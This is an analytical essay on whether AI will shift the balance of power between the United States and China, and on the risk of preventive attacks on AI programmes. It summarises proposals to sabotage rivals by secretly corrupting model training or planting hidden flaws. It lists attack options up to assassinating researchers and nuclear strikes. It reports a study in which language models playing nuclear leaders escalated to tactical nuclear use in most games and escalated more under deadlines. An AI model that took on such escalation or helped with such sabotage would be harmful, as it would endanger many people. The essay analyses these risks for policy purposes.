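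Data-centre capacity makes China look much closer to the United States in AI computing power than it is, because many data centres hold ordinary servers and Chinese AI chips do less work for the same electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China, a ratio of a little over two to one.

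New AI computing capacity worldwide is growing about 2.5-fold a year (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At that rate, sevenfold growth takes just over two years, so China is roughly two years behind in computing capacity. Its models are only three to nine months behind, which means its companies have been getting a lot out of limited hardware, the outputs of rivals' models, or both.

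As AI gets cheaper, a fixed lead in computing capacity gives a state less of an advantage in any particular task. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If the computing needed had fallen as fast as the price, a state with a seventh of its rival's capacity could have run as many copies of a given model as its rival could about eight months earlier. Advanced hacking is getting cheaper too. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the AI model GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users. The state with more computing capacity keeps its advantage mainly in the newest capabilities that are most expensive to run.

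A government also does not necessarily have all of its country's computing capacity at its disposal. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they use it mainly to serve customers. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a government would need in an emergency to redirect its country's computers to national purposes. A state with less capacity but closer links between its companies and its armed forces might do better on that measure.

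### From use to output

Adoption is slower than invention. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of their mechanical power in 1899 and about half by 1920. At first, owners replaced the steam engine that drove the whole building with one big electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned factories around many small motors. Pruet and colleagues think AI may be at a similar stage.

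The political scientist Jeffrey Ding built a theory of rising powers on this kind of delay in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that diffusion, the spread of a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, matters more to a state's rise than dominating a new industry, which is the usual explanation. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled further ahead economically because it spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States made better use of computers. On this view, the number of engineers who can fit AI into a hospital or a shipyard will matter more than which country has the best model in a given month.

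Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, which would favour the United States. But Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reports survey findings that favour China on AI in the physical world, such as robots and manufacturing. That would matter a great deal in a long war, which depends on factories. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But low revenue may reflect low prices rather than low use. Moonshot charged half as much as Anthropic did for its best-scoring model in October, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users.

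The measured effect of AI on output was small in its first years of wide use. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including programmers and teachers, through 2024. Those who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, and the study ruled out effects of more than 1 per cent on their pay or hours. Models have improved greatly since, so those results are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but even the latest models need people to fit them into real work. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that they could not yet do the jobs (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

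A short lag in models has little economic effect as long as AI raises growth only modestly. Suppose AI adds 2 percentage points a year to growth in both of the invented states, Arvonia and Belmark, but Arvonia gets the boost nine months later because its models are nine months behind. Belmark's economy gains about 1.5 per cent on Arvonia's, and then the gap stops widening. If Arvonia's models are just as good but its firms take five years longer to adopt them, Belmark gains about 10 per cent, almost seven times as much.

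### From output to weapons and armies

Armed forces can quickly get some benefits from AI that need only software. The American military's Maven system uses AI to pick out possible targets in images and other data. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had occupied some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's strength did not grow in proportion, because it had no more missiles or shells than before.

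Other gains take longer because they require an army to change how it fights. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the American navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on "the assimilation process". *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study (Burdette 2026), examined four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. It concluded that American forces should look for ways to use AI that rely on large numbers, deception, delegated command and resilient networks. Those forces have spent decades buying small numbers of very expensive ships and aircraft, so the study suggests they may have to change important parts of how they operate before they benefit.

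AI has probably changed the balance of power between the United States and China only a little so far. The clearest American lead is in computing capacity, which takes several slow steps to turn into military strength. Chinese models lag behind American ones, but only by a short time. Hacking is the main possible exception, because a six-month lead there could be usable at once and governments keep their best tools secret. The overall change may not stay small.

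### How a short lead could become decisive

The case for a sudden shift in power rests on AI speeding up its own development. Rendall and colleagues describe an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to design better algorithms and chips, leading to better AI systems that speed up the next round. AI coding agents already do a crucial part of the engineering in AI development. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

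Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next easier or harder to find. Suppose the first doubling in AI's ability to do research takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit into five years, unless something else, such as electricity, ran out first. If each takes 20 per cent longer, the tenth doubling alone would take more than five years.

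Acceleration also turns the same lead in months into a larger gap in capability. If AI capability doubles every 12 months, a state that is six months ahead has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes that state's AI 64 times as capable. The lead may also lengthen, because once AI does the research, the state with seven times the computing capacity can run seven times as many AI researchers.

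AI might let a state gain power without waiting for its economy to grow. It could produce a single discovery of great military value. Germany's invention of the Haber-Bosch process shortly before the First World War, for example, let it keep making explosives after the British blockade cut off imported saltpetre. AI could also help commanders plan more moves ahead than their opponents. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a trap that looks like a good opportunity to anyone who plans fewer than, say, ten steps ahead. A commander who went from planning eight steps ahead to planning 12 would now avoid the trap, so a modest improvement in planning could suddenly make a big difference.

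The extreme outcome is a decisive strategic advantage. Under the demanding definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a state has this advantage only if it can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is unclear whether this is possible, partly because the leading state would have to reduce the harm its rivals could do in retaliation to a tolerable level. They also note that rivals might expect the advantage to be temporary. A state that was dominant for 18 months might do a lot in that time, but it would have to act before its rivals caught up.

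### The arithmetic of growth

Faster economic growth is the slower route to dominance, but its effects are easier to calculate. If one economy grows by 10 per cent a year and another by 4 per cent, the ratio of the first to the second rises by 5.8 per cent a year (1.10 divided by 1.04) and doubles in about 12 years. The table compares this with a more extreme gap and two historical ones. The figures for Germany and Britain come from the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, in which Germany's economy went from 72 per cent of the size of Britain's in 1870 to 106 per cent in 1913.

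| Growth per year | Relative gain in five years | Years for the ratio to double |
|---|---|---|
| Germany 2.8%, Britain 1.9% (1870–1913) | 5% | 78 |
| China about 10%, United States about 3% (1980–2010) | 39% | 11 |
| 10% against 4% | 32% | 12 |
| 30% against 4% | 205% | 3 |

Germany's rise before 1914, the standard example of a dangerous power shift, was very slow by these standards. China's rise after 1980 was several times faster, about the pace expected when one economy grows 10 per cent a year and its rival 4 per cent, and it did not lead to a great-power war. But China started from a low base and was too weak to challenge the United States for most of that period. A 10 per cent growth rate in an economy that was already the world's largest would be new.

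In the bargaining model of preventive war, a shift in power rules out a peaceful deal only if it exceeds a threshold. As a rough rule, let each state's chance of winning equal its share of the two economies' combined output. If the two start level, the declining state's chance falls by 0.2 percentage points in the first year at Germany's pace, by 1.4 points if the rising state grows at 10 per cent and the declining one at 4, and by 5.6 points if they grow at 30 and 4 per cent. If the losses from war equal two years of the stake, the threshold is about 3 points when the rising state sets the terms next year and 23 when the declining state gets the best possible terms. Growth of 10 against 4 per cent is therefore too small a gap to rule out a deal on either assumption, at least over a single year. Growth of 30 against 4 per cent is enough if the rising state sets the terms. If the declining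 state gets the best possible terms, a deal remains possible even if that gap lasts for ten years.

The rule probably exaggerates the danger from growth, because a richer state needs years to turn its income into ships and missiles. But it could understate the danger from AI as a whole, because a breakthrough in hacking or targeting would change the odds of winning a war without changing economic output.

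Estimates of how much AI will raise growth vary widely, and nobody knows which are realistic. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most about 0.7 per cent in total over ten years, based on the limited range of tasks it could then do cheaply. At the other extreme, Pruet and colleagues cite a model by Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years if artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs no more than 2,500 times the computing used to train the largest models so far. If training runs grew as fast as new computing capacity does now, they would reach that size in about eight and a half years. Even growth that fast would shift relative power only if one state gained much more from it than another.

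### What a perfect intelligence could not do

Most objections to a sudden shift in power concern the work that remains after an AI model produces an idea. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Suppose a new missile takes ten years to develop and field, with four years for design and six for testing, building factories and training crews. If AI cut the design time to a month, the missile would still take just over six years. A one-year lead in AI would be gone long before the missile entered service, unless AI sped up the testing and building too.

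Alex Weisiger, a political scientist, goes further and argues that even a perfect intelligence would bring limited gains in conventional war, because capable opponents make themselves unpredictable (Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*). In rock, paper, scissors, even a perfect intelligence would win only a third of rounds on average against a player who chooses at random. Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940, a brilliant plan that would have failed if French and British generals had understood it sooner and sent their forces to the Ardennes. An AGI might find the best available gamble, but it could not be sure of winning.

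Physical facts also limit how much military advantage AI can provide. Modern armies survive by spreading out, hiding and giving up ground to gain time, and even a clever attacker still has to get through them. In Ukraine, defenders have soon responded to each new kind of drone with jamming or simple netting. Any system that gave one side a large advantage would become the other's main target, so the side with better AI would have to keep replacing what it lost. Weisiger thinks AI could most clearly outperform people at hacking, though it would have no reliable way into disconnected systems. Military victory also does not guarantee political success. The United States had far more than enough military strength in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted.

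Weisiger's argument is persuasive about cleverness and speed but weaker about production. If AI's effect on the battlefield is limited by how fast a side can replace its losses, a state whose AI also ran its factories could replace them faster than a rival without such factories. This would take robots and machine tools as well as models, which is one reason China's strength in manufacturing could matter more than its lag in software. Weisiger's argument also concerns wars between capable armies, and he expects the gap to widen between armies that have absorbed AI and weak ones that have not.

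Espionage could also shorten a lead. A trained model is a set of files, and a spy who copied them would give a rival the product of billions of dollars of computing. The rival would still need chips to run the model, which is where American export controls have the most effect. But if each side can steal the other's models, neither can count on keeping a lead for the several years it would take to build new weapons.

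### What rivals can see

Leaders have to judge all this from the outside, and the parts that are easiest to see are the least informative. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) show how much an outsider can learn from satellite images of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on and around its buildings, estimated how much heat these could remove, and used that to work out how much electricity the computers could use. Water vapour over a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans showed that the site was running. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to guess which chips were inside.

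Their estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, an almost fourfold range for a site that they studied closely. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ 15-fold. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI computing as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned expansion because there is too little information. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million.

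Satellite images cannot show an improvement in algorithms. A company that found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing would have the same buildings and the same electricity bill as before. Outsiders also cannot test a model that its owner has not released. Pruet and colleagues warn that an adversary may find it practically impossible to see an advance made inside a small data centre. Older military programmes gave more warning, since new missiles need test flights and new submarines need shipyards.

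Even open information is hard to interpret. Rendall and colleagues stress that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike aircraft or missiles, and that the tests researchers use to compare models are imprecise and often misleading. A state may also enter a crisis weaker than it thinks because it does not know that its rival has already broken into its networks. Both sides could therefore expect to win a war.

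Outsiders may also overestimate how much of a company's ability its government can use. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. The analysts repeatedly treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power, though it was a private company based in London. A government that reasons this way will count every model an American company announces as a gain for the American armed forces, even if they never use it.

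## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme

A government that overrates its rival's AI may conclude that it is about to lose control of its own future. It could try to catch up or make a deal, but it could also try to stop the rival by force, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iraq could not hit back with nuclear weapons, whereas the two leading AI programmes belong to the United States and China, which can destroy each other's cities. The argument that one of them would attack anyway has five premises:

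1. The trailing state expects its rival to dominate it once the rival has superintelligence.
2. It sees this coming early enough to act.
3. An attack would stop the rival, or delay it for long enough to matter.
4. The gain is worth the risk of retaliation.
5. The two states cannot reach a bargain that both would keep.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), whose *Superintelligence Strategy* started much of this debate, describe escalating measures a state could take against a rival's AI projects. It could spy on them, then secretly corrupt the training of a model so that it turns out worse than expected. It could then launch overt cyberattacks on the power or cooling of data centres, and finally bomb them. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every state knows that its rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance,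 none has much reason to make one.

In their view, the threat of attack already keeps the peace because a large AI project is easy to find and hard to protect. A state could bury its data centres, but that would take years, and a rival could strike before the work was finished. To keep the stand-off stable, they want states to tell each other which actions they would respond to and how, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

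### Expecting to be dominated

American leaders have given their rivals some reason to believe the first premise. Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Goldstein and Salib note that people often say the winner of the race will "rule the world". A Chinese official who takes such talk literally has a motive to stop the American programme.

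In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this to argue against racing to build superintelligence. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might well attack it. The United States would avoid this danger only if its rivals did not grasp the importance of superintelligence, could not detect the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The first contradicts the case for racing. The second is unlikely because the project would need so much equipment. The third requires a close race, which the United States might lose.

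Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would be decisive and do not try to show it. Someone who expects AI to bring only gradual gains can reject their conclusion, but also gives up the main reason for racing.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that superintelligence will emerge gradually, through many small steps, and will arrive in some fields long before others. Discoveries will still need validation and factories will still need building, so he expects neither side to face a single moment when the other gains absolute superiority. He also reports that neither government seems to expect such a moment. Most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a long contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

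Rendall and colleagues add that leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has seen one. They think this complacency makes preventive war less likely, but also makes governments careless about losing control of AI. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that leaders who understand how powerful AI might become are more likely to consider attacking a rival, so advisers who explain the technology to them could raise the risk of war.

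A state might also sabotage a rival's programme for fear that the rival would build a superintelligence and lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Even a promise never to use AI for conquest would therefore not remove every motive to attack.

### Seeing it in time

The first two premises are in tension, because the faster AI improves, the more decisive a lead could become and the less time a rival has to notice and respond. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a Chinese attack on American AI and thinks that a transition lasting months to years would satisfy both premises. It would be quick enough to leave China far behind but slow enough for Chinese intelligence to follow, especially as American AI companies probably cannot keep their work secret from a determined spy agency. China could still misread what it learned. Delaney notes that influential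 people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics prevailed and were wrong, China would realise this too late to respond.

Even a well-informed government would have trouble deciding when to act. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, which gave President Kennedy something definite to respond to. AI has no obvious equivalent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make this one of their main objections to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. If neither side knows which advance is the dangerous one, each will scrutinise the other with something close to paranoia, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state could also avoid provoking a response by making each new data centre or training run only slightly larger than the last.

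Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do over NATO territory before NATO shot it down, yet Russia would probably send more jets if it were sure that NATO would never fire. A state can also show its limits by starting with small cyberattacks and leaving time for talks. This is a good argument that vague threats deter, but a weaker one that a state would start a war, because a leader needs much more evidence to justify bombing a nuclear power than to make a vague threat.

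Scholars disagree about which stage would be most dangerous. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations more stable, because it would shorten the period in which nobody knows who is ahead. Her argument works only if AGI makes the balance of power clear when it arrives, and if the state that is behind accepts the result. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, sees the danger in unrestrained competition.

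### Whether an attack would work

RAND's other main objection, made by Mazarr, is that disabling the other side's AI would require hitting hundreds of targets in its homeland, which neither country can do without nuclear weapons. The problem is worse for China. American bombers and submarines could fire conventional missiles at Chinese data centres, but China has few conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland. Its established intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads, so Washington might assume that any long-range missile heading for the United States was nuclear.

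Delaney thinks the targets are more vulnerable than this suggests, because computing capacity is still concentrated in a limited number of large sites. Half of the possible attacks on his list would not need missiles at all:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- covert sabotage, for example by paying American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections
- assassinations of leading researchers
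- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- tactical nuclear strikes on the same targets
- nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across much of the country

He considers the later items far less likely than the earlier ones. China might also merely claim to have planted hidden flaws in American models. If the American armed forces could not rule out such flaws, they might avoid using the models for anything important.

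The best precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel. Around 2010 it destroyed roughly a thousand of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and kept expanding its programme, so the attack caused some delay but did not stop the programme, and it did not start a war.

The value of a delay depends on the size of the lead. Chinese models are three to nine months behind, so sabotage that delayed American companies by six months could erase most or all of the gap. It would do much less to reduce the larger American lead in computing capacity. Destroying a data centre also does not destroy the models trained there, since a company can keep copies elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how to build the next model.

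Mazarr also objects to MAIM on the grounds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could presumably block the attack, so a leader confident of getting there quickly would not fear the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that the attack would come earlier, while the project was still vulnerable, but the attacker would then have to act on weaker evidence. At present, an attack could probably delay a great power's AI programme but not end it.

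### Weighing the gain against retaliation

Suppose leaders think a nuclear war would be twice as bad as domination by their rival, and ignore every other drawback of attacking. An attack is then worthwhile if the chance of domination, multiplied by the chance that the attack would prevent it, is more than twice the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. The table shows how likely domination must seem before an attack is worthwhile.

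| Chance that the attack leads to nuclear war | Attack has an 80% chance of working | 40% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 25% | 62.5% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

A cyberattack with a 20 per cent chance of working and a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war is worthwhile if leaders think their rival is more than 10 per cent likely to dominate them. A missile strike with an 80 per cent chance of working and a 25 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war is worthwhile only if they think domination is more than 62.5 per cent likely. Leaders would therefore try sabotage long before they considered bombing, even if they thought the sabotage would probably fail.

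The two-to-one ratio is arbitrary, and leaders might choose a very different one. A ruling party that expected to lose power might consider domination as bad as nuclear war, which would halve every figure in the table. But domination might be mild. Delaney points out that a dominant United States might decide that overthrowing the Chinese government was not worth the trouble, particularly if a few Chinese warheads had survived.

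The risk of nuclear war is also the hardest number to estimate. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might expect to keep a limited attack from escalating, since both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange. Having non-nuclear methods could therefore make an attack more likely. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States and China going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity" in data centres. But they think a state might risk war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, particularly if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

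They cite the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even, so leaders have accepted risks as high as those in the bottom row of the table. But Kennedy chose a blockade, which left the next move to Moscow, and he was responding to nuclear missiles, not software.

### Delaney's odds

Delaney is unusual in giving probabilities. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three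 would happen.

That figure is the chance that sabotage slows AI development without the United States fighting on, not the chance of war. On the same numbers, the worrying outcome, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down, has a probability of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Even that outcome might not lead to war, because the United States might respond with sabotage of its own or move its computers somewhere safer. All the figures assume that the United States is on course to develop superintelligence alone.

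Delaney's individual numbers are guesses, and they are not independent, since he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a violent response. His middle estimate looks high for anything beyond cyberattacks, because no nuclear power has bombed another's homeland to stop it from developing a technology. It is plausible for cyberattacks alone, which states already often carry out against each other.

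### Attacking to keep a monopoly

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms, but higher for a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than for one trying to prevent a monopoly. Most of this debate, by contrast, assumes that the trailing state would attack.

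Their framework has four variables: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well the various preventive measures would work, how much the state would lose by taking them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. A state that expects to fight its rival sooner or later, or to face intolerable demands from it, gives up much less by attacking now. The danger of an attack is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages that whoever gets AGI first will keep. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up.

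There are good reasons to expect the leading state to be more dangerous than the trailing one. A government that already has AGI knows what AGI can do, whereas a trailing government has to guess. The leader could also use its AI to find the right targets and weaken the response, so its attack would be more likely to work and less likely to end in disaster (towards the top left of the table above). The programme it attacked would still be catching up, and might have fewer and less well-protected sites.

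The American nuclear monopoly is a counterexample, since the United States did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. But an AGI monopoly might offer easier and less visible options than a small stock of atomic bombs did. The United States might have behaved differently in the late 1940s if it could have crippled the Soviet bomb project with a cyberattack.

### Bargains and game models

The argument for attacking also requires that the two states cannot agree to hold back. Researchers at RAND have studied this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing is worth 4, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. If racing against a restrained rival is worth 12, each state does better by racing whatever the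 other does, and both end up with 4 instead of 10.

Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma. Winning it could bring war, loss of control over the AI or a dangerous concentration of power at home, so racing alone may be worth less to a state than mutual restraint. If racing alone is worth 8 instead of 12, a state should hold back as long as it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The states then need only enough evidence about each other to pass that threshold, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a state does better by racing however much it trusts its rival.

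Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation yields the most growth but both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse at each step. Repeated play usually helps players cooperate because they can punish a cheat in the next round, but it cannot help much if one round may leave the loser unable to punish anybody. When Root adds risks that both states share, such as misuse or an AI that escapes control, cooperation to stop the technology from spreading becomes possible. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to AGI* similarly concludes that both countries have an incentive to accelerate until some mechanism exists for coordinating a slowdown.

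These models can't predict whether governments would cooperate, because the result depends on payoffs that the modeller chooses. The dispute about AI is largely about whether the 12 in the example should be an 8. The models can still show which estimates matter, and the size of the shared risk seems to matter most.

### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of opposing nuclear states in 21 crises framed as power transitions. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to give way, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when a game had a deadline, which resembles the reasoning behind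 preventive war.

The exercise is a poor forecast of what governments would do. Nuclear states have been through many crises since 1945, and none has used a nuclear weapon in one. The models faced no risk of losing cities and did not answer to voters or generals. They were also trained on a great deal of writing by strategists, who discuss nuclear war far more often than leaders have come near it. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed considerably with the scenario.

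Such games are better evidence about AI systems than about states. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates how AI models tend to behave in scenarios about escalation, proliferation and arms control. Their behaviour will matter if leaders ask AI for advice during a crisis, and a model that becomes aggressive under a deadline would be a poor adviser to a government that fears falling behind.

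### Promising not to dominate

Each proposed remedy would weaken a different premise. Patell and Guest propose that the United States reduce other states' expectation of domination by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They do not regard this restraint as a favour to adversaries, because the United States would also benefit by avoiding a costly war.

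They identify two obstacles. First, a promise has to survive an enormous change in power. A state that breaks its word normally loses reputation or money, but these losses might look trivial next to what it could gain from dominating the world. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States profited. Second, intentions change, both because new leaders take office and because power changes the people who hold it. In 2015 the United States agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme, and in 2018, under a different president, it left the agreement.

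Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make domination difficult to achieve, not just damaging to the state that attempts it. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern their models' behaviour, or use hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain abilities. Delaney suggests that a model could also refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same safeguard. But a rival would have to verify that the model the armed forces actually used contained the rules, and Washington may not want to restrict itself so tightly.

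Signs of restraint can make an attack less likely even if they only partly convince the rival. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it if so, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to crush China. They would put the overall risk of being crushed at 20 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). If American measures cut the 80 per cent to 30 per cent, the overall risk falls to 7.5 per cent. That is below the 10 per cent at which, in the table of attacks, an unpromising cyberattack becomes worthwhile.

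### Sharing capability

A state could also reduce its rival's fear by letting the rival keep up. If both had similar AI at about the same time, there would be no monopoly to prevent or preserve. To some extent this already happens, since Chinese companies learn from American models and publish their own. Delaney gives China's confidence that it can follow quickly as one reason it might never need to attack.

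The American campaign against chip smuggling and model copying therefore gives a rival more reason for sabotage, because slowing the rival's progress makes American dominance more likely. The campaign's supporters seldom mention this drawback, but it does not make the campaign a mistake. Sharing AI with the rival would strengthen it, as territorial concessions would, and could also spread tools for hacking or making biological weapons.

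### Surviving an attack

RAND's researchers mostly prefer to make attacks fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Mazarr proposes both resilience and formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programmes.

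This is almost the opposite of MAIM, which depends on AI programmes staying vulnerable. Mazarr argues that MAIM misunderstands the Cold War, when second-strike capability kept the peace and the threat of a first strike endangered it. The Cold War comparison supports him on that point. But nuclear retaliation protected both sides, whereas protecting one state's data centres may leave its rival less secure. If China could no longer interrupt an American lead, it would have more reason to worry about where that lead was going, and more reason to strike before the protection was complete.

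Resilience therefore works best if the lead is small or if the measures mainly protect a state from its rival's AI. Better cyber defences for power grids and nuclear command systems, for example, make a country harder to dominate without helping it dominate others. They weaken the first premise as well as the third.

### Verifying a deal

Verification would make a bargain possible by letting each state check that the other was keeping to it. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. States have managed to verify past agreements under these conditions. Delaney adds that a government frightened enough to sabotage its rival's AI would probably also accept limits on its own.

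The optimism about distinguishing projects looks misplaced, at least for now, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence develop their most advanced models with the same data centres, staff and methods as the products they sell. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, objects that AI is a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It also suspects that China, which is behind, would gain from slowing others down while trying to speed up. Some contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues also think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and propose an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

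Computing capacity is the easiest thing to check, because it takes up space and uses electricity. Satellite images give only rough estimates, so a limit that relied on them would leave plenty of room for cheating. Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips but would have trouble telling whether they were serving customers or training a new model. Neither government has agreed to let the other's inspectors in.

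## Five ways AI could shift power, and what the evidence implies for each

If rival states don't agree to hold back, the technology and their choices will determine how AI shifts power, and the danger of war depends on the kind of shift. Five scenarios cover most of the possible shifts. They differ in who gains, how fast, and what kind of international system results.

| Scenario | Who gains, and how fast | System that results | Nearest RAND outcome |
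|---|---|---|---|
| American lead | The United States pulls far ahead within a few years | One state far above the rest | The New '90s; Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads |
| Chinese overtaking | China catches up and passes the United States, probably over a decade or more | Two great powers, with China the stronger | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Level race | Both gain quickly, and the lead keeps changing hands | Two great powers, about equal | Cold War 2 |
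| Wide spread | Many states gain as capable AI becomes cheap | Several great powers | The Wild Frontier |
| Slow growth | Every economy gains a little, over decades | Much like today's | None |

The last column refers to a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. It describes eight outcomes, sorted by whether one actor or several develop AGI and by who ends up stronger. The RAND team interviewed 26 experts and chose the outcomes that would change the world most, not the most probable ones, so none of the eight corresponds to slow growth.

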